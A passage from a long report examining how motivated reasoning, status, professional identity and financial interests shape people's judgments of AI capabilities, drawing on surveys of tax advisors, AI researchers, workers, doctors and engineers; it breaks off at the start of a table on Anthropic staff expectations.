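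Respondents guessed how much of the work in four occupations machines could already do. Some then saw the Job-Futuromat's scores next to their own guesses, and everyone guessed again. The table's last column shows the average change among those who saw all four scores.

| Occupation | Official score | Share of respondents who guessed lower | Upward revision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
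| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 |
| Tax advisor | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 |

The 99.3% for clerks is less striking than it looks, because nobody can guess higher than 100%. The figure for tax advisors is more informative, because they had plenty of room to guess above 62%, yet only 2.3% guessed that high about their own occupation.

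A wish to feel irreplaceable might explain how automatable the advisors thought their own work was, but not how automatable they thought their clerks' work was. The advisors own the firms and expected to gain from automation. When the official scores led them to raise their estimates, they also raised their forecasts of profit growth by 2.6 percentage points and revenue growth by 1.6, but wage growth by only 0.3. A government schedule fixes the prices of many standard tax services, so a firm whose clerks work faster earns more by serving more clients. Among respondents who saw no scores, about 72% still regarded automation as an opportunity. If people simply believed what suited them, these employers would have overestimated how much of a clerk's work machines can do.

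Inexperience with generative AI may partly explain why employers rated tax clerks' work as less automatable than the official score does. In the smallest firms, more than two-thirds of respondents never used it, and in firms with more than 11 employees 39% never did. But the employers' estimates may also have been more accurate than the official score. The Job-Futuromat gives clerks 100% because software exists for essentially all the tasks it lists for them, such as bookkeeping, payroll and tax filing. Respondents said they still hire clerks because clients want confidentiality and someone to explain things to them, and some clients hand over a year's receipts in a box. In 2023 Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. Firms that can't find clerks have a strong reason to automate the job if machines can do all of it, yet these firms were still hiring. Brüll and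 colleagues stress that the scores measure what is technically feasible, and that regulation and the way firms are organised can hold automation back. That is a fair defence of the method, but the shortage makes it hard to take 100% literally.

The way respondents changed their minds is better evidence about motive. They revised their guesses by fewer points for advisors than for clerks, but this alone doesn't show that they resisted the news, because a score of 62% left them less distance to move than a score of 100%. Brüll and colleagues therefore calculated a learning rate, the weight that people give to new information. Someone who gives it a weight of w moves from their old estimate to

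(1 − w) × old estimate + w × official score

Suppose two advisors think machines can do 20% and 40% of a clerk's work, and each gives the official figure of 100% a weight of one quarter when revising their estimate. Their estimates rise to 40% and 55%, so the gap between them shrinks by a quarter, from 20 points to 15. Researchers can therefore estimate the weight given to the official figure from how much such gaps shrink.

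The gaps between advisors' estimates and the official scores clearly shrank for clerks and assistants. For the advisors' own occupation, the learning rate was indistinguishable from zero. Advisors raised their estimates for it by nine points on average, but those who had been furthest below the official score apparently moved no more than those who had been close to it. They seem to have raised their estimates a little in response to the news, without giving much weight to the score itself.

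This is the strongest sign of the first prediction in either German study, since the same people gave the same database more weight when it described their employees' jobs than when it described their own. But motivated reasoning may not be the cause. Someone who has advised clients for twenty years knows the job well and should give an outside estimate of it less weight. Brüll and colleagues suggest that respondents held stronger views about senior roles or thought them more complex. The result for auditors fits this explanation, because the learning rate for that role was only marginally significant even though few respondents were auditors with their own jobs to protect.

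### What AI researchers expected for their own job

Ignorance of the technology is a less convincing explanation when the workers are AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, following up the 2016 and 2022 surveys described above. They asked when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do them better and more cheaply than people. They told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", repeating an instruction from the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022).

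The researchers expected their own job to be the last of the four to be automated. According to the 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, they gave it a later date than any other milestone in the survey except the automation of every occupation. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often gave answers in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56). One version of the question about AI researchers was also skipped more often than any other question. About 90% of those who saw it answered, compared with an average of 96% for other questions.

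The respondents gave late dates for occupations in general, not just for AI researchers, as those in the 2016 survey had. They thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't expect even odds for every occupation until 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, because a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. The respondents also gave surgeons a date after 2047, so part of the delay for AI researchers comes from asking about a job instead of a task.

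Respondents gave earlier dates when the survey asked about the tasks that make up AI research. They expected AI to be able to replicate a published machine-learning study in 12 years, and to carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference in 19. They expected only six of 39 tasks to take more than ten years, including these two. But the six also included wiring a new house and proving theorems for top mathematics journals, which are not AI researchers' work.

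Some results AI companies reported in 2026 make these dates look much too late. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic, where AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. In another project, an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a top machine-learning conference.

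This evidence doesn't settle the forecasts, because a workshop paper has to meet a lower standard than the one the survey described, and an AI that needs supervision hasn't made the job fully automatable. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can finish in hours or days. But the order in which respondents placed the four occupations already looks doubtful. The same paper argues that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is done at companies that know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Researchers could have made that argument in 2023, but perhaps their closeness to the job made them more aware of its difficulties than of how easily its results can be measured.

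AI researchers' forecasts for their own job did change, however. Grace and colleagues found that the expected date for automating it moved about 22 years earlier between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, in the version of the question that asked for dates. The date for surgeons moved by about six years and the date for retail salespeople by three and a half, while the date for truck drivers hardly changed. The date for AI researchers was the latest and so had the most room to move, and most respondents were new. Still, if a wish to be irreplaceable had determined these answers, the date for the researchers' own job should have moved the least.

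By 2025 many leading researchers openly expected AI to do their work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees generally expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Exposure to automation can't explain this difference, because both groups do work that AI is learning to do. The company researchers may see more capable systems, but they also earn more if AI succeeds, and some presumably joined because they already expected it to succeed.

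### Who expects to be replaced

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) provides the best support for the second prediction. It reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026 with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

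Earlier machines mostly threatened routine manual work, but today's AI mostly does office work. The white-collar workers who see the greater threat are in the occupations where other researchers have found the most AI use and the most potential for automation. If a tendency to avoid unwelcome facts were the only influence on their answers, they should have reported the smaller threat.

The mix of countries could account for some of the difference, but not all of it. The survey in India reached mainly educated city-dwellers, so 84% of its workers were white-collar, compared with 65–71% in the other countries. Indian respondents were also more concerned about automation. Even if Indian workers of both kinds had been 30 percentage points more likely than others to expect replacement, their larger share of the white-collar group would account for only about five of the 12 points.

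The first prediction could be partly right. Nobody knows how many white-collar workers AI will replace by 2036, so 40% may be far too low. Workers could recognize that they are more exposed than plumbers and still underestimate how much more, as the clerk in the opening example did.

There is some evidence that using AI at work makes people think their jobs are more automatable. In the Indian sample, Jacobs found that people who actively used AI in their jobs rated those jobs 0.28 standard deviations more open to automation, but were 0.17 standard deviations less worried about AI's effects on society. Fear alone would probably have raised both. A person who watches AI draft their reports learns what it can do in their own job, and may also come to like the tool. But Jacobs didn't assign anyone to use AI, so the causation is uncertain. People in the most automatable jobs may have more use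 for it.

Older measures of exposure to automation poorly predict workers' attitudes to new technology. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a January 2024 survey, sponsored by Amazon, of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. More of them expected robots and AI to improve their pay, safety and autonomy than expected the reverse. People whose work involved solving complex problems were more positive. Doing routine tasks was not the strongest predictor of attitudes, even though economists have long considered routine work the most vulnerable to automation.

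These answers mix judgments about what the technology can do with hopes about who will benefit, as one experiment within the survey shows. Armstrong and colleagues described an imaginary new technology called Alpha and told one randomly chosen group that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. This group was more optimistic about Alpha's effects on their work than people promised nothing. Another group, who were told they would have a say in how their employer used Alpha, was no more positive than those promised nothing. Because the researchers assigned the bonus at random, the result shows that a financial stake can change attitudes to automation. But the bonus also made Alpha a better deal, so the first group could like it more without deceiving themselves. To find bias, the researchers would have had to ask how well Alpha worked, which the bonus didn't affect.

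### Doing the tasks and keeping the job

A worker who says "AI can't do my tasks" is making a capability claim. One who says "I will keep my job" is making an impact claim, and it can be true even if the first is false. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the hours in an occupation, and the lower cost multiplies demand for its services by g. The number of workers needed, as a multiple of the present number, is then

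(1 − s) × g

If AI replaces half the hours of work in an occupation and demand doubles, employers need as many people as before. If demand grows by only 20%, they need 60% as many. Radiologists have so far been in the first situation. If AI could do all of an occupation's work, no growth in demand would save the jobs, though the law or customers' preferences might.

German law allows only licensed tax advisors to prepare certain filings, such as those of limited liability companies, so an advisor can accept the official 62% figure and still reasonably expect to stay in business. A copywriter, by contrast, may be right that AI writes badly and still lose her job, because her employer disagrees or because customers will accept worse writing at a lower price.

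The two German experiments suggest that workers and employers respond differently to the same kind of information. In 2022, workers in exposed occupations who learned their official score became more concerned that their job would no longer exist in a few years. Tax advisors who learned the scores for their staff didn't significantly change their plans for hiring or dismissals over the next three years, and they posted no fewer vacancies. The comparison is loose because the surveys covered different occupations in different years. Still, the tax advisors, who decide which of their staff keep their jobs, apparently saw little connection between a high score and a smaller staff.

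People can think AI is able to do their job without expecting it to replace them, so a survey about job loss is a poor measure of what people think AI can do. Of the white-collar workers in Jacobs's survey, 57% thought AI was unlikely to replace them. Some of them may think AI can't do their work, while others may use it all day and expect their employer to give them other work.

Motivated reasoning is easier when the evidence is ambiguous, and the evidence about AI's abilities has become less ambiguous since 2022. A programmer who has seen AI write working code would find it hard to deny that it can, but nobody can prove to him that his employer will need fewer programmers in 2030. We might therefore expect worried workers to first concede that AI is capable, and then become more confident that its effect on jobs will be limited. Narayanan argues for a limited effect using evidence of how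 software teams spend their time, so a worker who reaches the same conclusion may just have followed a good argument.

A gap between what people expect for themselves and what they expect for everyone else can suggest wishful thinking. Lergetporer and colleagues cite German figures in which 53.8% of people thought economic structural change would produce more losers than winners, but only 26.6% counted themselves among the losers. If people judged their own prospects correctly, the majority view could be true only if fewer than 26.6% won and more than 46.8% neither won nor lost. In Jacobs's survey, British and American workers also thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves. Danish and Indian workers thought the opposite, so the belief that automation mainly affects other people is not universal.

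## How status and professional identity affect judgments of AI

A licensed tax advisor might let software do most of her work and keep her clients and income. She could still lose status, because people respect experts partly for doing what few others can. An expert who fears that loss has a motive to doubt AI even if her job and pay are safe.

### What experts lose when their skill becomes common

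People usually infer someone's skill from their work. Suppose 50 people in a company of 1,000 can write a certain kind of program. Anyone who sees such a program can be confident that its author is one of the 50. Now suppose AI lets half of the other 950 produce an equally good one. Then 525 people could have handed it in, and only 50 of them, about 10%, could have written it unaided. The 50 experts are as skilled as before and may earn as much, but others can no longer tell from their programs that they are experts.

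Office workers and professionals may have the most status to lose from AI. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) points out that cognitive skills still bring high status and that machines are now surpassing people at them.

Experts also define themselves by what they can do. An identity threat is an experience that a person sees as devaluing a role they define themselves by. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two such threats to doctors. AI can threaten their professional recognition, meaning their status as experts, or their professional capabilities, meaning their control over treatment and ability to care for patients.

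Experts can protect their identity without disputing what AI can do. A translator might refuse to use translation software, or she might decide that producing the words was never the important part of her work. The superforecasters who expected AI to beat them soon, but said this would mean little, may have been doing something similar. The translator is resisting a capability claim only if she underrates how well the software translates, and few studies of identity threat have measured whether people underrate AI's abilities.

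### Identity threat among doctors and psychologists

Between 2017 and 2019, Jussupow and colleagues surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians. Participants read about a fictional system called Sherlock, modelled on IBM's Watson, that ranked treatment options for each patient. According to the description, some clinics already used Sherlock, and 90% of its recommendations agreed with those of renowned cancer specialists. Participants then rated how threatened they felt and how much they resisted the system.

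People who felt that Sherlock undermined their sense of worth or competence resisted it more (correlation 0.49). The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction, but its table of results shows a positive correlation. Fear for professional capabilities also strongly predicted resistance. Fear of losing status was a weaker predictor, and when the researchers included both fears in one model, it was linked to resistance only indirectly, because people who feared for their status also tended to feel threatened as individuals.

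These results are weaker evidence of disbelief than the word "resistance" suggests. The study measured resistance by agreement with statements such as "I do not want Sherlock to change the way I make clinical decisions," and a doctor could agree with that while believing everything in the description. The questions about capabilities also included the fear that doctors using the system would treat their patients less well, which is a medical reason to object whether or not a doctor's identity is at stake.

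One part of the survey that comes closer to measuring doubt asked participants how much they agreed that such systems would matter only in the distant future, were unlikely to be technically feasible, or were too abstract for them. Those who felt more personally threatened tended to agree more, with a correlation of 0.31. This is consistent with threatened people telling themselves that the technology is far off. But the correlation is modest, and lack of knowledge could explain some of it, because people who knew less about such systems also tended to feel more threatened and to think the systems were more distant.

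The physicians felt less personally threatened than the students, scoring 1.92 compared with 2.78 on a six-point scale, and resisted Sherlock slightly less. We would expect the opposite if established experts resisted AI because they had the most standing to lose. Jussupow and colleagues think experienced doctors believe they have unique skills that AI can't replace, whereas students have yet to acquire any. The doctors' belief may be accurate, or it may be a way to avoid feeling threatened.

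A more recent survey found that identity threat adds little to other explanations of people's intention to use AI. In 2025, Pye, Hazell and colleagues surveyed 201 psychology staff and trainees in Britain's National Health Service about generative AI (*Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, 2026). How useful and easy to use respondents thought it was, together with what their colleagues and supervisors thought, accounted for 78.3% of the variance between people in their intention to use it. Adding either threat to professional capabilities or threat to sense of self raised this to 78.7%. When the researchers added both, neither had a reliable independent link with intention, probably because the two overlapped so much.

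The increase of 0.4 percentage points measures only what identity threat adds to a model that includes perceived usefulness. If a psychologist feels threatened and therefore judges AI to be less useful, that effect appears in the model as an effect of usefulness. Motivated reasoning would work this way, so the small increase doesn't rule it out. But the low opinion may equally well come from experience, since someone who has seen AI write poor clinical notes may both think it useless and worry about what it will do to the profession.

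Of the 146 people who gave reasons for not using AI in their clinical role, 70 raised ethical concerns, mainly about confidentiality. Another 36 said they didn't trust the output, and 36 gave reasons that Pye and colleagues classed as threats to professional identity, including a fear of losing clinical skills and a feeling that using AI would be cheating. Pye and colleagues acknowledge that the fear of losing skills may be justified, since medical research suggests that doctors who use AI do less diagnostic reasoning.

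Only 14% of the staff never used AI in their personal lives, compared with 41% who never used it in their clinical role. Many of those who never used it clinically therefore had first-hand experience of what it could do.

### How radiologists weigh AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz reported an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions didn't consistently do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, so they seem to have been defending their expert judgment against a machine.

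However, the radiologists also made a mistake that this explanation doesn't fit. The AI had examined the same X-ray, so its prediction partly repeated what they had already noticed. They treated it as independent evidence, which gave it too much weight. A radiologist protecting her status would have no reason to do this. We might expect both mistakes from people who have never learned to combine a machine's probability with their own.

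Radiologists may discount AI predictions for reasons unrelated to status. A radiologist knows the reasons for her own reading but sees only a number from the AI. People also tend to respond too little to evidence of any kind, as the students in Mobius and colleagues' experiment did even when the news about their intelligence was good. Researchers could test for a status motive by giving radiologists the same predictions and telling some of them, chosen at random, that a colleague had made them. If radiologists discounted the predictions attributed to a colleague just as heavily, a threat from AI couldn't be the reason.

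### The competence penalty

Professionals who use AI can lose standing with their colleagues. Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu studied a large technology company that had installed an AI coding assistant on all its engineers' computers. The company promoted the assistant and had found that it raised productivity by up to 30%, but only 41% of the 28,698 engineers used it even once during 2024, according to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025).

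In an experiment, 1,026 engineers reviewed identical Python code. Researchers told each engineer, at random, that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI. On an 11-point scale, reviewers rated the author's competence at an average of 6.80 when told the author had worked without AI and 6.18 when told the author had used it. Their average ratings of the code's quality were closer, at 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

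*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers rated engineers' competence 9% lower when they believed the engineers had used AI. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) opens with the same finding but later wrongly reports that reviewers rated the code itself 9% worse. This confuses a judgment about the engineer with a judgment about what AI can produce.

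The size of this competence penalty depended on who the author was and who was reviewing.

| Reviewers and authors | Change in competence rating when the author used AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.62 |
| Male author | −0.41 |
| Female author | −0.83 |
| Reviewers who had used the assistant | No significant change |
| Reviewers who hadn't used it | −0.90 |
| Men who hadn't used it, reviewing a female author | −1.79 |

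According to the figures, male engineers' rating fell when they used AI, by about half as much as the women's. Gai said in an interview for HR Reporter's *Competence penalty* that the men's rating stayed the same.

Reviewers could lower an author's rating without being biased against AI, because code written with help is weaker evidence of the author's own skill. In the earlier example, the programs stopped showing who the 50 experts were for the same reason. But this doesn't explain why reviewers lowered women's ratings more than men's for the same code. Reviewers credited women with less of the AI-assisted work (35%, compared with 40% for men), but the gap in competence ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

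The reviewers thought about equally well of the code whether or not they believed AI had helped write it, so the penalty for the author is not evidence that they doubted AI's abilities. If they marked the author down because AI had done part of the work, they must have thought AI could do it.

Fear of the penalty may have kept some engineers from trying the assistant. Gai and her colleagues asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Among those who expected almost no penalty, 61% had used the assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. But the average answer was below 2 on a seven-point scale for both men and women, so most engineers weren't very worried, and the fear can explain only part of the low use.

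Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University found a similar penalty in other kinds of work. Neowin's *Using generative AI at work makes co-workers question your competence, study claims* reports that they ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. In one experiment, people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone about it.

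In another experiment, participants read descriptions of employees and rated those who had help from AI as lazier and less competent. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference, unlike in the engineering experiment. A third experiment simulated hiring, and participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to choose candidates who did. In the last experiment, the penalty was smaller when AI was clearly useful for the task.

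Reif and her colleagues also found that people thought less of employees who had used AI than of those who had relied on human assistance, according to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026). Both groups had help, so needing help can't be the whole reason people thought less of those who used AI.

The penalty may fade where nearly everyone uses AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review four pieces of code in late 2025. They randomly varied whether the author was junior or senior and whether the code came with a note that AI had helped. The note had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one Gai and her colleagues had found. Almost 98% of the reviewers used AI to write code. The result fits the earlier experiment, in which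 reviewers who had used the assistant also applied no penalty.

Some reviewers may not have noticed the note, which was one sentence in a short message above the code. At least some did read it, since 28 of the 238 written comments on code with the AI note mentioned AI, compared with 7 of the 236 on code without it. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, and its engineers may feel that criticising a colleague for using one would be unwelcome.

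The same engineers did rate identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it. Status can therefore bias experts' judgment of work they can examine directly, even if using AI no longer lowered anyone's status at this company.

Other researchers expect a penalty for using AI to persist. Butler and colleagues describe 13 experiments in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, even if only for proofreading. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear.

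In some experiments, people did think less of the work itself when they believed AI had made it. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Participants rated identical slogans lower when told they came from AI instead of a human professional. Butler and colleagues also describe an older study in which software engineers rejected patches more often when researchers labelled the patches as machine-made.

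Nikolova and colleagues surveyed the general public, so few participants can have been professional slogan writers with a reputation to protect. Their judgments may simply reflect an expectation that AI writes poor slogans. Participants also found the task slightly less meaningful when they thought AI had written the slogans, and were 3.4 percentage points less likely to contribute one of their own. Even people with no professional stake may feel their contribution matters less once AI can make it.

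AI systems can show a similar bias. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), language models reviewed research papers. Every model gave ratings between 0.22 and 4.12 points lower when told that an AI was the author, but there was no evidence of a penalty for papers written with AI assistance. Language models may have absorbed human attitudes from human writing, but they have no careers or professional pride, so the result suggests that a reviewer can mark down AI's work out of learned expectation alone.

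The competence penalty can also make AI look less capable than it is. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, notes that many workers hide their use of AI to avoid being judged, and that freelancers have particular reason to because they depend on clients' reviews. If people hide their use of AI when it works well, but its mistakes make that use obvious, their colleagues will mostly see the mistakes and could sincerely underestimate AI.

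### The AI effect

People can also respond to a machine's success at a task by deciding that the task never required intelligence, a tendency known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that as soon as researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just a computation.

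According to Simmons, after the program AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people who discussed such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. Santoro and Monin wondered whether people treat AI as a rival group and change their idea of what makes humans special to stay ahead of it. They ran five studies with 5,111 participants.

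In one study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of 20 human attributes. They saw a small gap between humans and AI for ten of them, including logic, language and memory, and a large gap for the other ten, including humour, morality and love. About 800 other participants then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that AI seemed to lack than those who read about trees did.

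The remaining studies tested whether participants were instead responding to any humanlike description of something non-human, or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect persisted, and just mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce it.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes humans share with AI, but participants who had read about AI considered logic and language just as essential to being human as other participants did. If people were moving the goalposts in the way McCorduck described, we would expect them to have downgraded these attributes. The studies asked what is essential to being human, not what AI can do or whether it is intelligent, and someone who values love more after reading that AI is good at logic has accepted that claim about AI.

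In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made it familiar. They don't know whether people who now use chatbots every day still feel threatened by new advances. They also ask what people will do as AI acquires more of the attributes considered distinctively human.

People don't always defend human uniqueness when a machine starts to resemble them. *AI-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which machines with social and emotional abilities led people to see human employees as less human and to treat them worse. When the machines had abilities that no human has, people contrasted them with humans instead.

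The philosopher Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve status. He argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they can't easily imagine one without the other. When a machine acts intelligently but clearly isn't self-aware, they deny that it is intelligent. He thinks the same assumption made people overestimate ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, because they imagined feelings behind its replies. He draws on theories of consciousness and the writings of AI's critics, but offers no experiment to test whether people reason this way. If he is right, some critics who seem to be protecting human pride have only confused intelligence with consciousness.

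### When it is fair to change the standard

Changing the standard after a machine meets it can be the right response. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. This was a reasonable guess, because people who play excellent chess can also do many other things that require thought. Chess was an easily measured proxy for that broader ability. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do little else. Its victory showed that chess was a poor proxy, because a machine could play superbly without the broader ability.

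Krašovec claims that people deny AI's intelligence only after the fact, and never say beforehand that a task doesn't require intelligence. Alan Turing is a partial counterexample. He predicted in 1950 that people would come to speak of machines as thinking, and The New Atlantis points out that he based this on machines holding a convincing conversation, not on their playing chess or proving theorems. Someone who agreed with him in 1990 could later be unimpressed by Deep Blue's chess without having changed their standard.

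The history of the term "artificial intelligence" also makes it harder to say what the original standard for success was. Bender argues that it was a marketing term from the start. In her account, the researchers who coined it in a funding proposal needed a label that would unite several different problems and appeal to a funder. If people never agreed on what would count as success, they can later disagree about it in good faith.

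People are most clearly moving the goalposts when they count a machine's failures on a test against it but give it no credit for passing the same test. Suppose Lena thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system can reason well about unfamiliar problems. She gives it a 40% chance of passing a new test, and says that a failure would lower her estimate to 20%. A pass must then raise it to 45%, because her estimates after the two results, weighted by how likely each result is, have to average 30% (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45%). She can't consistently lower her estimate after a failure if she would dismiss a pass as meaningless.

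Lena can depart from this rule if she learns something about how the system passed. If the system had seen the questions in advance, or used a method that works only on that test, the pass may deserve little weight. She should then say which ability the test didn't measure and how to measure it. Critics of Deep Blue could do this easily because it couldn't hold a conversation or read a newspaper. A critic who says only that a system is "just matching patterns" hasn't named anything the system won't be able to do.

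It also helps if critics write down their next standard before a machine meets it. Chatbots can now hold the kind of conversation Turing had in mind. Someone who once accepted his test and now rejects it may be right that fluent conversation, like chess, is a poor measure of intelligence. But a person who has abandoned both standards should also notice that machines keep gaining abilities sooner than he or she expected, and should move up the date by which he or she expects them to meet the next one. That doesn't require calling any of these abilities intelligence.

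Some critics have never changed their standard. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* starts from Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It concludes that no feat shows that a computer is thinking, because feats show only the progress people have made in instructing computers. Krašovec would answer that this describes older programs better than today's AI, which developers train on data because they don't know how to write the instructions. The article's position is at least consistent, since it predicts that computers will keep performing feats that look like thinking, but it therefore gives no grounds to doubt a claim about what AI will be able to do next.

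## How financial interests shape the claims of companies, investors and critics

Some people stand to gain or lose far more money from how AI is viewed than a doctor or a programmer does. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, while its revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of the year (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). To pay for these commitments, it needs its models to become much more useful or much more widely used. Other people earn money when the public believes this won't happen, including investors who bet against AI companies and writers with sceptical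 books to sell.

### Three routes from money to opinion

Money can affect what people say about AI in at least three ways. People may say things they don't believe because it pays. They may come to believe what it pays them to say, which psychologists call self-persuasion. Or they may already hold a belief and take a job that rewards it, which is selection. Any of these could fill a company with employees who sound confident, and selection can do so without anyone lying or reasoning badly.

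Lying is hard to prove without private documents. During the internet boom, Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch, wrote emails disparaging some of the stocks he was recommending to the public. In 2003 he agreed to pay $4 million and accept a lifetime ban from the securities industry, without admitting wrongdoing. Milder forms of deception are probably more common. In a survey of executives by the consulting firm Emergn, about 20% of American leaders said that the reports they receive on their companies' use of AI are more positive than the facts support, and some described staff who kept quiet about failures. A chief executive who repeats such a report may believe it.

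In research published in 2022, the economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele tested whether debaters at two international competitions persuaded themselves of the side they had to argue. The organisers assigned sides at random. After learning their side, debaters answered factual questions related to the motion, with a reward for accuracy. They also made a choice about charitable donations that revealed their attitude to the subject, and estimated how likely their side was to win. On all three measures they leaned toward their assigned side, and the debate did little to bring the two sides' views closer together. The founder of an AI company may spend years persuading investors, recruits and reporters, compared with about an hour for a debater, but founders choose what to argue for.

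Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested whether bankers were lying or sincere about the housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. They examined the homes that managers in the mortgage-securities business bought and sold for themselves between 2004 and 2006. Managers who knew that house prices were about to collapse should have sold, or at least put off buying. But the managers as a group were on average no more cautious than comparable lawyers and stock analysts, which suggests that many people who profited from the housing bubble believed in it.

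Share sales at AI companies are a similar but weaker test. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. An employee who sold might have doubts about AI, but people with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some shares anyway.

AI companies can employ a high share of people who expect rapid progress even if nobody changes their mind after joining, because believers may be more likely to join. Suppose 10% of 10,000 programmers expect very rapid progress, and one in ten of these believers joins an AI company, compared with one in a hundred of the others. The companies then employ 100 believers and 90 doubters, so 53% of their programmers expect rapid progress. Some founders also held this belief before they started their companies. Shane Legg wrote in 2009 that he had been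 predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025 for ten years, and he co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year. Money from DeepMind can't have caused a belief he already held, though it may have made the belief harder to give up. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that company leaders give earlier dates for advanced AI than the average expert does, and either selection or self-persuasion could be the reason.

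Research on industry funding shows how closely conclusions can match funders' interests, but usually can't show why. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. The industry could have paid scientists to say this, changed their minds, or sought out the few who already thought so.

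The link between financial interests and claims is weaker in medicine, where regulators demand trials. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturers' studies of drugs and devices were 34% more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions, though they did about as well on standard checks for bias. Manufacturers may have compared their products with weak alternatives, published only their successes, or paid mainly for trials of treatments that already looked promising. An AI company has similar freedom to choose which test results to announce.

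### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of an AI company's staff with those of the public. In August 2026, Anthropic put largely the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and, through a polling firm, to 10,980 American adults. The table combines the results with figures from NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

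| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
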